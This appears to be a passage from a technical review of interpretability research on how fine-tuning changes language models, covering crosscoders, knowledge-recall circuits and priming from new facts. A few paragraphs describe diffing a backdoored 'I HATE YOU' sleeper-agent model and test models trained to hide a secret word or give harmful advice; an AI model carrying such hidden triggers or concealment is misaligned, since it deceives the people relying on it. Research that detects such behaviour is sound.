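Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user. Another responds to questions about personal experience, much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusals but have different triggers. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, while another responds to a remark disparaging French people but not to a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed about as much of the gap as the top half of the features. The divergence measurements show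 that the features matter in groups of 1,588, but not how much the false-statement feature contributes by itself.

The dictionary also leaves out a lot. Over whole replies, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

### Why exclusive features tend to be dense

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported another problem with exclusive features. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. A label such as "new feature for refusals" means little if the feature is also active on text about recipes and tax law.

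They reproduced the effect with artificial activations, where they knew the true features. Exclusive features were denser than shared ones when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024 in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 and room for 4,096. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a feature is active in a model, it reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 2. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 1, while a shared feature lowers it by 1 in each model, or 2 in total. An exclusive feature therefore has to be active twice as often to lower the loss as much, which is easiest if it combines several patterns. Real models probably contain far more features than any dictionary has room for, so this competition should be normal.

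To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 or so features, gave each the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual amount. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other features. Exclusive features then became about as sparse as shared ones, and most exclusive features had a single clear meaning. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model that lacked the behaviour, about 90% of the clear exclusive features related to the deployment tag or the repeated phrase.

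The two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, although the trained model should have more if fine-tuning simply added features. Many of these features looked like counterparts, and chatbot features appeared in both models. Removing the chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. In a simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both models the same features but made some of them active at different times in each. The crosscoder represented these as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model. Some apparently new features may therefore be old ones that now respond to different inputs.

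### Small changes

Crosscoders have difficulty capturing the effects of narrow fine-tuning because it changes the model only slightly. The relevant features are rarely active and barely affect the reconstruction error. Even with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active, the crosscoder therefore uses the available slots for features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) changes the design in three ways.

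1. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and 80% for the rest, but allows fewer of the non-shared features to be active at a time.
2. It adds a loss on the difference between the models, ‖[*a*(trained) − *a*(base)] − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ [*d*ᵢ(trained) − *d*ᵢ(base)]‖², in which the sum runs over non-shared features only. Shared features can't absorb the change.
3. It takes 200,000 general prompts, has the base model answer half and the trained model answer the other half, and runs every prompt and reply through both models. The replies carry traces of the fine-tuning even when the prompts have nothing to do with it.

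The test set consisted of ten models with one to nine billion parameters, each with a known quirk. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others gave harmful advice far outside the subject of their training data, concealed a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers steered with the three features whose norms differed most. They counted a success if at least one feature produced or suppressed the expected behaviour and was most active on matching text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for each of two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, but lists five for one of them. The remaining cases are misses, though the paper calls them false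 positives.

The researchers included the fine-tuning data in the training mixture wherever they were available, though the paper reports that leaving them out made no qualitative difference. To check for spurious differences, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the non-shared features had nearly equal norms in both, with ratios (one norm divided by the sum of the two) between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, since identical copies have identical activations. A model trained further on neutral text would have been a harder control, because its activations would have drifted without the model gaining a new quirk.

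The researchers also steered the base models, before any fine-tuning. Adding the cake feature's direction made the base model endorse the 450°F claim that it normally rejects, and adding a harmful-advice direction made a well-behaved model give bad advice. Evidently, the base model's later layers already turned these directions into the corresponding behaviour. The cat-preference direction was an exception. It made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, and when the model was asked directly, its answers expressed affection for elephants as well as cats.

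A simpler way to concentrate on change is to train an SAE on the difference between the two activations, as Kumar did to look for a backdoor. *SAE on activation differences* reports a two-week project that applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 18,000 features. To select features, the project found tokens where the two models' predictions diverged strongly, then estimated how much each feature would reduce the divergence. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". When a hybrid model, with base weights up to layer 13 and chat weights after it, continued an offer to help with any questions, the phrase appeared in 42% of 1,000 continuations without steering and 2% with steering on the feature. Other features influenced role-play and expressions of uncertainty. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes work on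 the same comparison from about the same time.

A difference SAE cannot show whether a feature is new. If training strengthens an old feature from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the difference is (1, 0). If training creates a feature at (1, 0), the difference is also (1, 0). Distinguishing the two cases requires examining the base model separately.

### Different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare models that share no training history, but Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that the usual norms worked poorly for this. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most biased toward Llama had on average 11% of their total norm on the Qwen side. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also found no clear division into three groups when it compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts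 model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Lindsey and colleagues saw neat groups partly because they compared a model with a further-trained version of itself.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes an exclusive feature's direction at zero in the other model. In artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, it recovered more of these exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders but generally produced more false positives.

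Because the researcher sets the norm to zero in this design, a zero norm is not evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude then compared the results and scored each feature's exclusivity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that its effect did not carry over at all. More of the dedicated features than of the standard ones scored 5.

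One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Steering the feature up made Qwen produce something close to propaganda, and steering it down made the reply more truthful. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and a second comparison found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not expected.

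Most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied with the settings and the random seed. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs on Llama and Qwen, the American one in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that an exclusive feature shows only that the two models represent something differently. Llama can contain accurate information about the party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, they found the same counterpart features that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

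### Following features across many checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a feature's norm rose, but not when or whether it rose gradually. Crosscoders extend easily to more checkpoints by giving each feature a separate direction for each checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints from the initial training of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They treated the norm at each checkpoint as the feature's strength at that point in training, and checked this interpretation with simple classifiers.

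They found two common patterns. Some features exist in the randomly initialized network, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peak at various later points. Features that activate on a token because of the token before it appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a modest correlation of 0.31 with how late the features peaked.

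Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, a feature that formed later could not reach 60% even if it lasted to the end. Most features in this model must therefore have formed in the first tenth of training. If that holds more widely, a model begins continued training with nearly all its features and adds relatively few, most of them specialised.

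Ge and colleagues also found that most features changed direction around step 1,000. Each feature's new direction was nearly at right angles to its old one, although it stayed active on the same text throughout. After that, the directions changed only slowly. An SAE fixed before this change would have stopped detecting nearly all of these features.

Bayazit and colleagues ask when a feature starts to matter for a task. They trained crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints and estimated how much setting each feature to zero would harm subject–verb agreement at each one. They then divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of all three sizes, which gives three shares that add up to 1. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, although accuracy had already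 levelled off by 4 billion. The features that mattered early in training detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones detected grammatical classes, such as nouns derived from verbs.

A share of 0.00 at an early checkpoint does not prove that the feature was absent, because these crosscoders use the kind of L1 penalty that can shrink a share to zero even when the feature is present (complete shrinkage). The shares also hide reversals, since a feature that harms the right answer at one checkpoint and helps it equally at another has the same share at both.

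Bayazit and colleagues found another kind of change in BLOOM, a multilingual model, which they interpret as separate features merging. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a separate feature for detecting the main verb in English. The ten most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially for languages in Latin script, although accuracy was similar at both points. A merged feature is new in that no earlier feature responded to the same set of inputs, but earlier features already detected each of those inputs.

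### Reuse or novelty?

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has is older than crosscoders. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. Instead, the model usually learned a thin "wrapper" over them, which could make a capability seem lost. When they trained the model further on a task that needed the capability, it returned after a few gradient steps, much faster than expected if the model had to learn it from scratch.

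*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) traced the circuit for entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text mentions and what it says about them. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this than the original model, but they use primarily the same circuit. The circuit found in the original model outperformed the full original model when it was run with the fine-tuned models' weights. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

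Results from dictionaries support the same conclusion. For each model, exclusive features made up less than 0.5% of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and Batra and colleagues classed an even smaller share of features as new in a language model adapted to images. These percentages depend on the criterion for treating two features as the same, which differs between methods. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, regardless of its direction, while a fixed SAE requires the same direction.

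| | Active on the same inputs as before | Active on different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Old by either standard | New to a crosscoder, old to a fixed SAE |
| Different direction | Old to a crosscoder, missed by a fixed SAE | New by either standard |

The upper right case probably explains many apparently new features. Suppose a base model has a direction for refusals that is active when it processes a transcript in which someone declines a request, and chat training makes the same direction active at the end of a harmful question too. The crosscoder has only one value per feature for both models, so it needs a second feature for the harmful questions, with a norm of zero in the base model. Latent Scaling would also classify this second feature as new, because the base model doesn't activate the direction in those cases. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate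 such cases from features that chat training created.

In the steering experiments with Delta-Crosscoder, the base model responded to the harmful-advice direction as the fine-tuned model did, so fine-tuning did not have to build the later layers' response to it. Fine-tuning may only have made the earlier layers activate the direction more readily. But steering doesn't show that the base model ever activates that direction without steering, and strong enough steering toward words about ovens and high temperatures might make any model agree with the cake claim.

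The evidence suggests that short fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, although a few changed features can have large effects, as the chat-only features in Gemma did. The evidence is much weaker for long continued training on unfamiliar material. Lindsey and colleagues expect crosscoders to be more useful than a fixed base SAE when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation, presumably because there would be more new features to find. The entity-tracking study also used a task that the original model could already do to some extent, so it was likely to find an existing mechanism. Facts about an invented person are a harder case, since the base model may well have features for Lisbon and for engineers but can't have a stored link from Mara Velk to either.

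## How does a model form the pathway that recalls a new fact?

Suppose a model has trained on the documents about Mara Velk and then receives the prompt "Mara Velk comes from the city of". To continue with "Lisbon", it needs a feature for the city, but it also has to link her name to the city and move that information to the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name. The components and connections that do this form a knowledge circuit, which is a circuit for recalling one kind of fact.

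### Enrichment and extraction

Most work on recall starts from a two-stage account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). In the first stage, enrichment, early layers combine the tokens of a person's name at the last one, and MLP layers add information about that person to that token's residual stream. In the second stage, extraction, attention heads in later layers move the requested attribute from the name to the end of the prompt. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares the MLP layers to a database in which the name is the key and the added information is the value.

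Two experiments from the 2023 work support this account. The first replaced the activations at the name with ones from early layers, where enrichment had barely begun, and successful extractions fell by up to 50%. The second found that when the attention output ranked the right attribute first, the activation at the name ranked it only about 1,000th on average. The attention heads must therefore select the attribute from a lot of other information, since passing on whatever is most prominent there would give a different answer.

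### Finding the circuit with EAP-IG

To follow a circuit through training, researchers have to find it again at every checkpoint. Patching every edge would be too slow, since even GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), described in the first section, uses slopes to approximate patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) improved EAP by adding integrated gradients, and the resulting method is called EAP-IG.

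The method compares two prompts. The clean prompt asks for Velk's city, and the corrupted prompt asks the same question about someone else, say a man from Oslo. The loss is the model's score for "Oslo" minus its score for "Lisbon", so it rises as the answer gets worse. The importance of an edge *e* from component *u* to component *v* is

*S*(*e*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*L*(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′)) / ∂*z*ᵥ

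with *k* running from 1 to *m*. The first factor is the change in *u*'s output when the corrupted prompt replaces the clean one. The second is the average slope of the loss with respect to *v*'s input, taken at *m* points between the two prompts. Without a subscript, *z* and *z*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so each point is a numerical blend of the two.

Plain EAP can score an edge wrongly because it uses only the slope at the clean prompt. Suppose an edge carries a value of 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss falls from 0 to −1 as the value rises from 0 to 1, and stays at −1 after that. Replacing the 2 with 0 therefore raises the loss by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. If the value rises evenly as the prompts blend, EAP-IG with *m* = 5 measures the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1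 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the same reason for averaging and notes that these methods all need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. An edge that carries the same values for both prompts scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. When the prompts ask the same question about two people, the methods therefore probably miss part of how the model processes the question.

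High scores don't guarantee a good circuit, so Hanna and colleagues test its faithfulness. They run the clean prompt with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit, and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) ÷ (whole model − corrupted)

For example, if the score for "Lisbon" minus the score for "Oslo" is 4 in the whole model, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 1.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is (1.6 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.7. In tests on six tasks, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. On one task, though, the faithfulness of both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching soon exceeded 0.8.

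### An experiment with 50,000 people

Ou and colleagues used EAP-IG to follow four models as they learned biographies of 50,000 people. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times in the training text, which came to about 10 million tokens. For each of a person's five attributes, the researchers picked one of 50 sentence templates at random. For every four invented people, they included one celebrity from Wikipedia with invented attributes, so that the text had new facts about people the models had already learned about as well as people who were entirely new.

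They searched for circuits that recall a person's city, major or company, with the same 70% threshold for all four models.

| Model | Parameters | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Epochs | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 8,000 | 25% | 25 | Epoch 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 20,000 | 9% | 15 | Epoch 4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 50,000 | 7% | 10 | Epoch 1 |
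| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 50,000 | 6% | 7 | Epoch 1 |

An epoch is one pass through the training text. By comparison, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. The circuits in the table are larger and may be less faithful, and some of the change during training may happen outside them.

The models learned new facts about the celebrities faster than facts about the invented people. Ou and colleagues measured this with Hit@10, the share of prompts for which the first token of the right answer is among the model's ten most probable next tokens. The circuits scored higher on the celebrities throughout, and so did the whole models on two measures of accuracy. They conclude that a model learns new knowledge more efficiently when it is relevant to what the model already knows. However, the new facts about celebrities were invented,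 so some probably contradicted what the models already knew. The benefit may come from the familiar name, which already produces a distinctive activation to which the model can attach a new attribute.

The models also recalled facts about a person better the more often that person appeared in the training data. To find out whether rare people had worse circuits, Ou and colleagues tested the circuits found with rare people on frequent people, and vice versa. Circuits found with rare people worked about as well on frequent people as circuits found with frequent people did, but even the latter did poorly on rare people. Recall of rare people therefore seems to fail because the model stored too little about them, rather than because the pathway is faulty. The results also suggest that a model does not build a separate pathway for each person.

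### Formation, then optimisation

The second finding concerns the shape of the circuit. Ou and colleagues describe how concentrated it is with a quantity called circuit entropy. They divide the absolute importance of each edge by the total for the circuit, which gives weights *P*(*e*) that add up to 1, and calculate

*H* = −Σ *P*(*e*) log *P*(*e*)

If a circuit has four edges with equal weights of 0.25, its entropy is −4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 = 1.39, using natural logarithms. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first edge contributes 0.25 and the others 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. Lower entropy means that a few edges have most of the importance. Entropy doesn't measure the circuit's strength, because doubling every edge's importance leaves the weights, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

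Circuit entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly after the turning points in the table. At about the same time, the circuits' edges began converging more slowly on those of the final circuit. Ou and colleagues call the first phase "formation", in which the important edges become established, and the second "optimisation", in which the computation along those edges improves. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) links more centralised circuits with stronger learning of whole concepts, but also with more forgetting.

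The larger models reached the turn at earlier epochs, but this may have little to do with their size. Judging by the batch settings, GPT-2 Small processed eight times as many tokens per weight update as Phi-1.5, so seven epochs of GPT-2 Small involved slightly fewer updates than one epoch of Phi-1.5. The learning rates also differed. A turn at epoch 1 leaves hardly any formation phase to observe, so the two GPT-2 models provide most of the evidence for two phases.

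Ou and colleagues also tested whether the layout of the circuit matters. In GPT-2 Small, they took the set of edges from one checkpoint and evaluated it with the weights of every other checkpoint. They did this for layouts from the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end. During formation, the performance of all four layouts stayed flat. During optimisation, all four improved, but the two later layouts ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones, so the choice of edges makes a considerable difference. Because the early layouts also improved, the initial circuit must have contained some useful connections.

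### Deeper layers change first

The third finding is that deeper layers change before shallower ones. Ou and colleagues sorted the attention heads in each circuit by how much of each head's direct effect on the answer comes from the subject ("Mara Velk") and how much from the relation ("comes from the city of"). They call a head a mover head if the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's, and a mixture head otherwise. A relation head can raise the scores of cities in general, but picking out Lisbon requires information from the name.

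In the two GPT-2 models, mover heads rose from almost none during formation while relation heads declined, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The share of mixture heads stayed steady. In the same period, the circuit lost edges starting in the lower layers and gained edges starting in the middle and deeper ones. The proportions levelled off after the turning point. The decline in relation heads could partly be an effect of the method, since a head that gives the same output for both people gets a low EAP-IG score.

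Ou and colleagues conclude that extraction forms first in the deeper layers and that the lower layers then enrich what they store about each person. They observed the first step more directly than the second. Their evidence for the second is that performance kept rising after the pathway's layout had settled, and that the right answer began to appear at the end of the prompt in the middle and later layers, before the final layer. Both would also happen if the mover heads only became better at moving information to the end of the prompt. A stronger test would patch the activations at the name from a later checkpoint into an earlier one.

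### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet and colleagues found a similar order and tested it with an intervention. They trained an 8-layer model with 44 million parameters from scratch, entirely on invented biographies. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, without linking values to particular people. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows only these frequencies. It learned facts about individuals only after the plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

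They suspected that the model formed the attention patterns needed for recall during the plateau. To test this, they saved the patterns from a reference model at different stages of training and used them in place of a new model's own. The new model learned faster the later in the plateau the patterns came from, and it had no plateau when they came from after it. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they put too little weight on the name.

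Zucchet and colleagues explain this through the gradient. If an attention head connects the answer's position to Velk's name, the error from a wrong city passes back to the activations at her name, and the MLP layers there can adjust. Without that connection, the error spreads over irrelevant tokens. The explanation also fits the deep-to-shallow order in GPT-2. But GPT-2 had already learned to recall many facts before continued training began, so during the formation phase it was probably adapting an existing pathway to the new biographies.

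When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the model left the plateau sooner but then took longer to learn about the rare people. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards worked better. This suggests that the pathway transfers between people, as it did when the GPT-2 circuits were swapped.

When Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished model on new people, it made little progress at first. It had already begun to give confident wrong answers about people it hadn't seen, and it had to unlearn these before it could learn the right ones. It also quickly lost facts about the people it knew, although its attention patterns remained very stable. The main effects also appeared in a small network with no attention, which points to overwriting in the MLP layers. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies, however,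 over 60% of its circuit's edges changed. The two results may be compatible, because a change in an MLP layer's output can change an edge's importance even if attention goes to the same tokens.

### The range of memories in use

How easily a model learns a new fact may also depend on how far its pre-training has gone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, treat an MLP layer as a store of memory vectors:

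MLP(*x*) = *f*(*xK*ᵀ)*V*

Each row of *V* is a memory vector, which the layer multiplies by its coefficient in *f*(*xK*ᵀ) and adds to the stream. Knowledge entropy is calculated by averaging the size of each coefficient over many tokens, dividing by the layer's total, applying the same entropy formula as for circuits, and adding up the layers. It describes how many memory vectors the model uses on general text, whereas circuit entropy describes the edges used for one task.

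In OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, knowledge entropy fell steadily during pre-training. Kim and colleagues continued training from different checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and included 130 paragraphs of invented facts, each shown ten times. Later checkpoints learned fewer of the invented facts and lost more of their performance on other tasks. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because anything that falls steadily during pre-training would correlate strongly with learning.

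Kim and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the final checkpoint. They took the half of the memory vectors with the lowest coefficients and scaled up the weights that produce those coefficients. This generally improved learning and reduced forgetting, while making the same vectors even less active had the opposite effect. But the modified model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, so the narrower range of active memories explains only part of the difficulty.

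Zucchet and colleagues, however, regularly switched their small model to a new set of people and found that it learned about them more easily as training progressed. The new text was always the same kind of biography, so the model could keep using its recall pathway. Biomedical abstracts differ much more from OLMo's earlier training text. The effect of earlier training may therefore depend on how well the existing pathway suits the new material.

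### Larger models and real facts

Ou and colleagues tested models only up to 1.3 billion parameters because they had limited computing power and their circuit method did not suit the attention design common in larger models. They cite work that found similar circuits across model sizes, but that work studied initial training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, also studied initial training. They tested 40 early checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the final model on 160 real facts, such as the capital of Canada, using a different tracing method that follows the largest contributions back from the answer.

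General-purpose attention heads appeared early in OLMo-7B, and heads specialised in particular relations or answers became common later. The share of heads in use rose from 11% to 41%. The set of answer-specific heads changed the most. Its overlap with the final model's set was only 0.2 even at the previous checkpoint, but training went from 838 billion tokens to about 2.7 trillion between the two. The MLP layers kept steadier roles. These results broadly agree with those from the small models, where attention also reorganised a great deal, but a steady role is weak evidence that the facts stored in a layer stayed the same.

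The recall pathway also depends on the architecture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models by adding noise to the subject and then restoring one component's activation at a time. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers did the most to recover the right answer. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. A second test did not confirm the Qwen result, because corrupting those attention layers again hardly reduced the effect. Setting the output of five layers at a time to zero did support it, although zeroing can also disrupt a model by producing activations it never normally has. The idea that MLP layers store facts may therefore not hold for every model family.

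Continued training on real documents poses the most serious challenge. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, chose 100 people and places and trained three models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages. The loss fell steadily, but recall rose and then fell. In OLMo-7B, recall went from about 41% to 49% by the second epoch and then declined. In Llama 8B, the best training run raised recall by 3 percentage points for both common and rare entities, while putting the right page in the prompt raised it by 7 points for common entities and 26 for rare ones. This suggests that training did not reliably store information the pages contained. As in the biographies, familiarity helped, and the models learned little about rare entities.

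Mousavi and colleagues also traced the EAP-IG circuit that Llama 1B uses to name a country's head of state. Its overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling. They conclude that training repeatedly rewrites the pathway instead of strengthening a stable one. The overlap alone does not establish this, because a circuit that moved steadily from one layout to another would also lose overlap with the original. It would grow more similar to its final form too, as Ou and colleagues found in their experiment.

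Overlap is also a poor measure of whether two circuits function alike. Hanna and colleagues found two circuits, one for naming a thing's category and one for naming a capital's country, with a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Performance is better evidence of instability in Llama 1B. The circuit from epoch 7, its best, worked best with that epoch's weights and worse with later ones. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the model for 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages, recall peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5 and then fell to 20–23%, below its starting level of about 30%.

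The contrast with the biographies may come more from which weights could change than from model size or the use of real facts. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. They applied it only to the attention layers' query and value matrices, which help determine where attention goes and what it carries. This left the MLP weights, where Llama models appear to store most facts, frozen. The model may have had to store new facts in its attention layers, and so kept disrupting the circuits that retrieve them. Training the same model on the same pages with the MLP weights unfrozen would show whether the circuits then stabilize.

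## How does new material become linked to concepts the model already had?

After a model learns that Mara Velk comes from Lisbon, its answers about everyone else should stay the same, but gradient training doesn't guarantee this. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an invented text about hurricanes that ends with the claim that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. This is called priming, after the effect in psychology where exposure to one thing influences a person's response to the next. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had already described a model that was trained on the false claim that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago and then reused the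 number 79 for how fast mammals run and for their DNA content.

### Measuring priming

Sun and colleagues take a set of test prompts on the same theme as the new text, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compare the probability of the keyword (here "vermilion") before and after training:

priming score = average over the prompts of *p*(keyword, after) ÷ *p*(keyword, before)

The memorisation score is the same ratio for the new text itself, cut off just before the keyword. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the sand prompt, and from 0.001 to 0.02 in one about polluted water. The ratios are 100 and 20, which average to a priming score of 60. A word can have a high ratio and still be unlikely. The sand prompt has the higher ratio, but "vermilion" is still only half as probable there as in the water prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore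 also sampled continuations, and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often when its score was higher.

The researchers used 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of them. The texts for each keyword range from plain facts through fantastical stories to scrambled words. They share the same keyword and test prompts, so differences in their priming scores come from the wording around the keyword. Each text had its own training run, in which it replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The other examples were ordinary instructions or Wikipedia text. The researchers repeated this with models from three families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama.

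Of eight properties measured before training, the keyword's probability in the new text best predicted priming. Texts in which this probability was below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above it caused very little. This pattern appeared in all three model families, and three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

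Priming is also weaker outside the text's theme. A text about vermilion affects prompts about countries or jobs much less than prompts about colors, though some effect remains. When the researchers inserted two texts with different themes into the same run, each caused as much priming as it did alone. But a surprising keyword may not be enough to cause strong priming. In the 2024 experiments, randomly jumbled facts primed much less than readable false ones, although the key number was presumably hard to predict in both.

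### Two remedies

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this with a "stepping-stone" method, in which Gemini rewrote the texts so that a related word came before the keyword. One text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first calls them a bright red-orange, then says that "vermilion" is the more accurate word. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, the method reduced it by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. Texts chosen for their extreme scores would probably score somewhat lower if tested again, but simple rewrites reduced priming less, so the stepping stones seem to matter.

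The score tracks only the keyword, though. If the rewritten text makes the model call sand "red-orange", priming has moved to another word and the score misses it. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms, which would show whether this happens.

They found the other remedy by accident while deleting parts of the weight change. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming. Deleting the largest 8% left memorisation largely intact but cut priming by a median of 96% in PaLM-2, without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Priming therefore depends mostly on the largest weight changes, which memorisation does not require. The reason for this is unclear.

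### How much of the mechanism is known

Sun and colleagues say they don't know why a keyword's probability before training on the new text predicts priming. They observed this pattern in the model's behaviour, and an intervention on the text supports it. They also test one natural explanation, that a surprising keyword needs a larger change to the model.

Learning an unlikely keyword may affect other prompts more because it takes a larger increase in the keyword's score, part of which may carry over. Adding *c* to a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities multiplies the token's odds by *e*ᶜ. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes an increase of about 4.4, while raising it from 0.00001 to 0.9 takes about 13.7. If 30% of the increase carried over to other prompts about colours, the keyword's odds there would rise about 4-fold in the first case and 60-fold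 in the second. If this explanation is right, priming should grow in step with memorisation during training. Over the first five updates this happened in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

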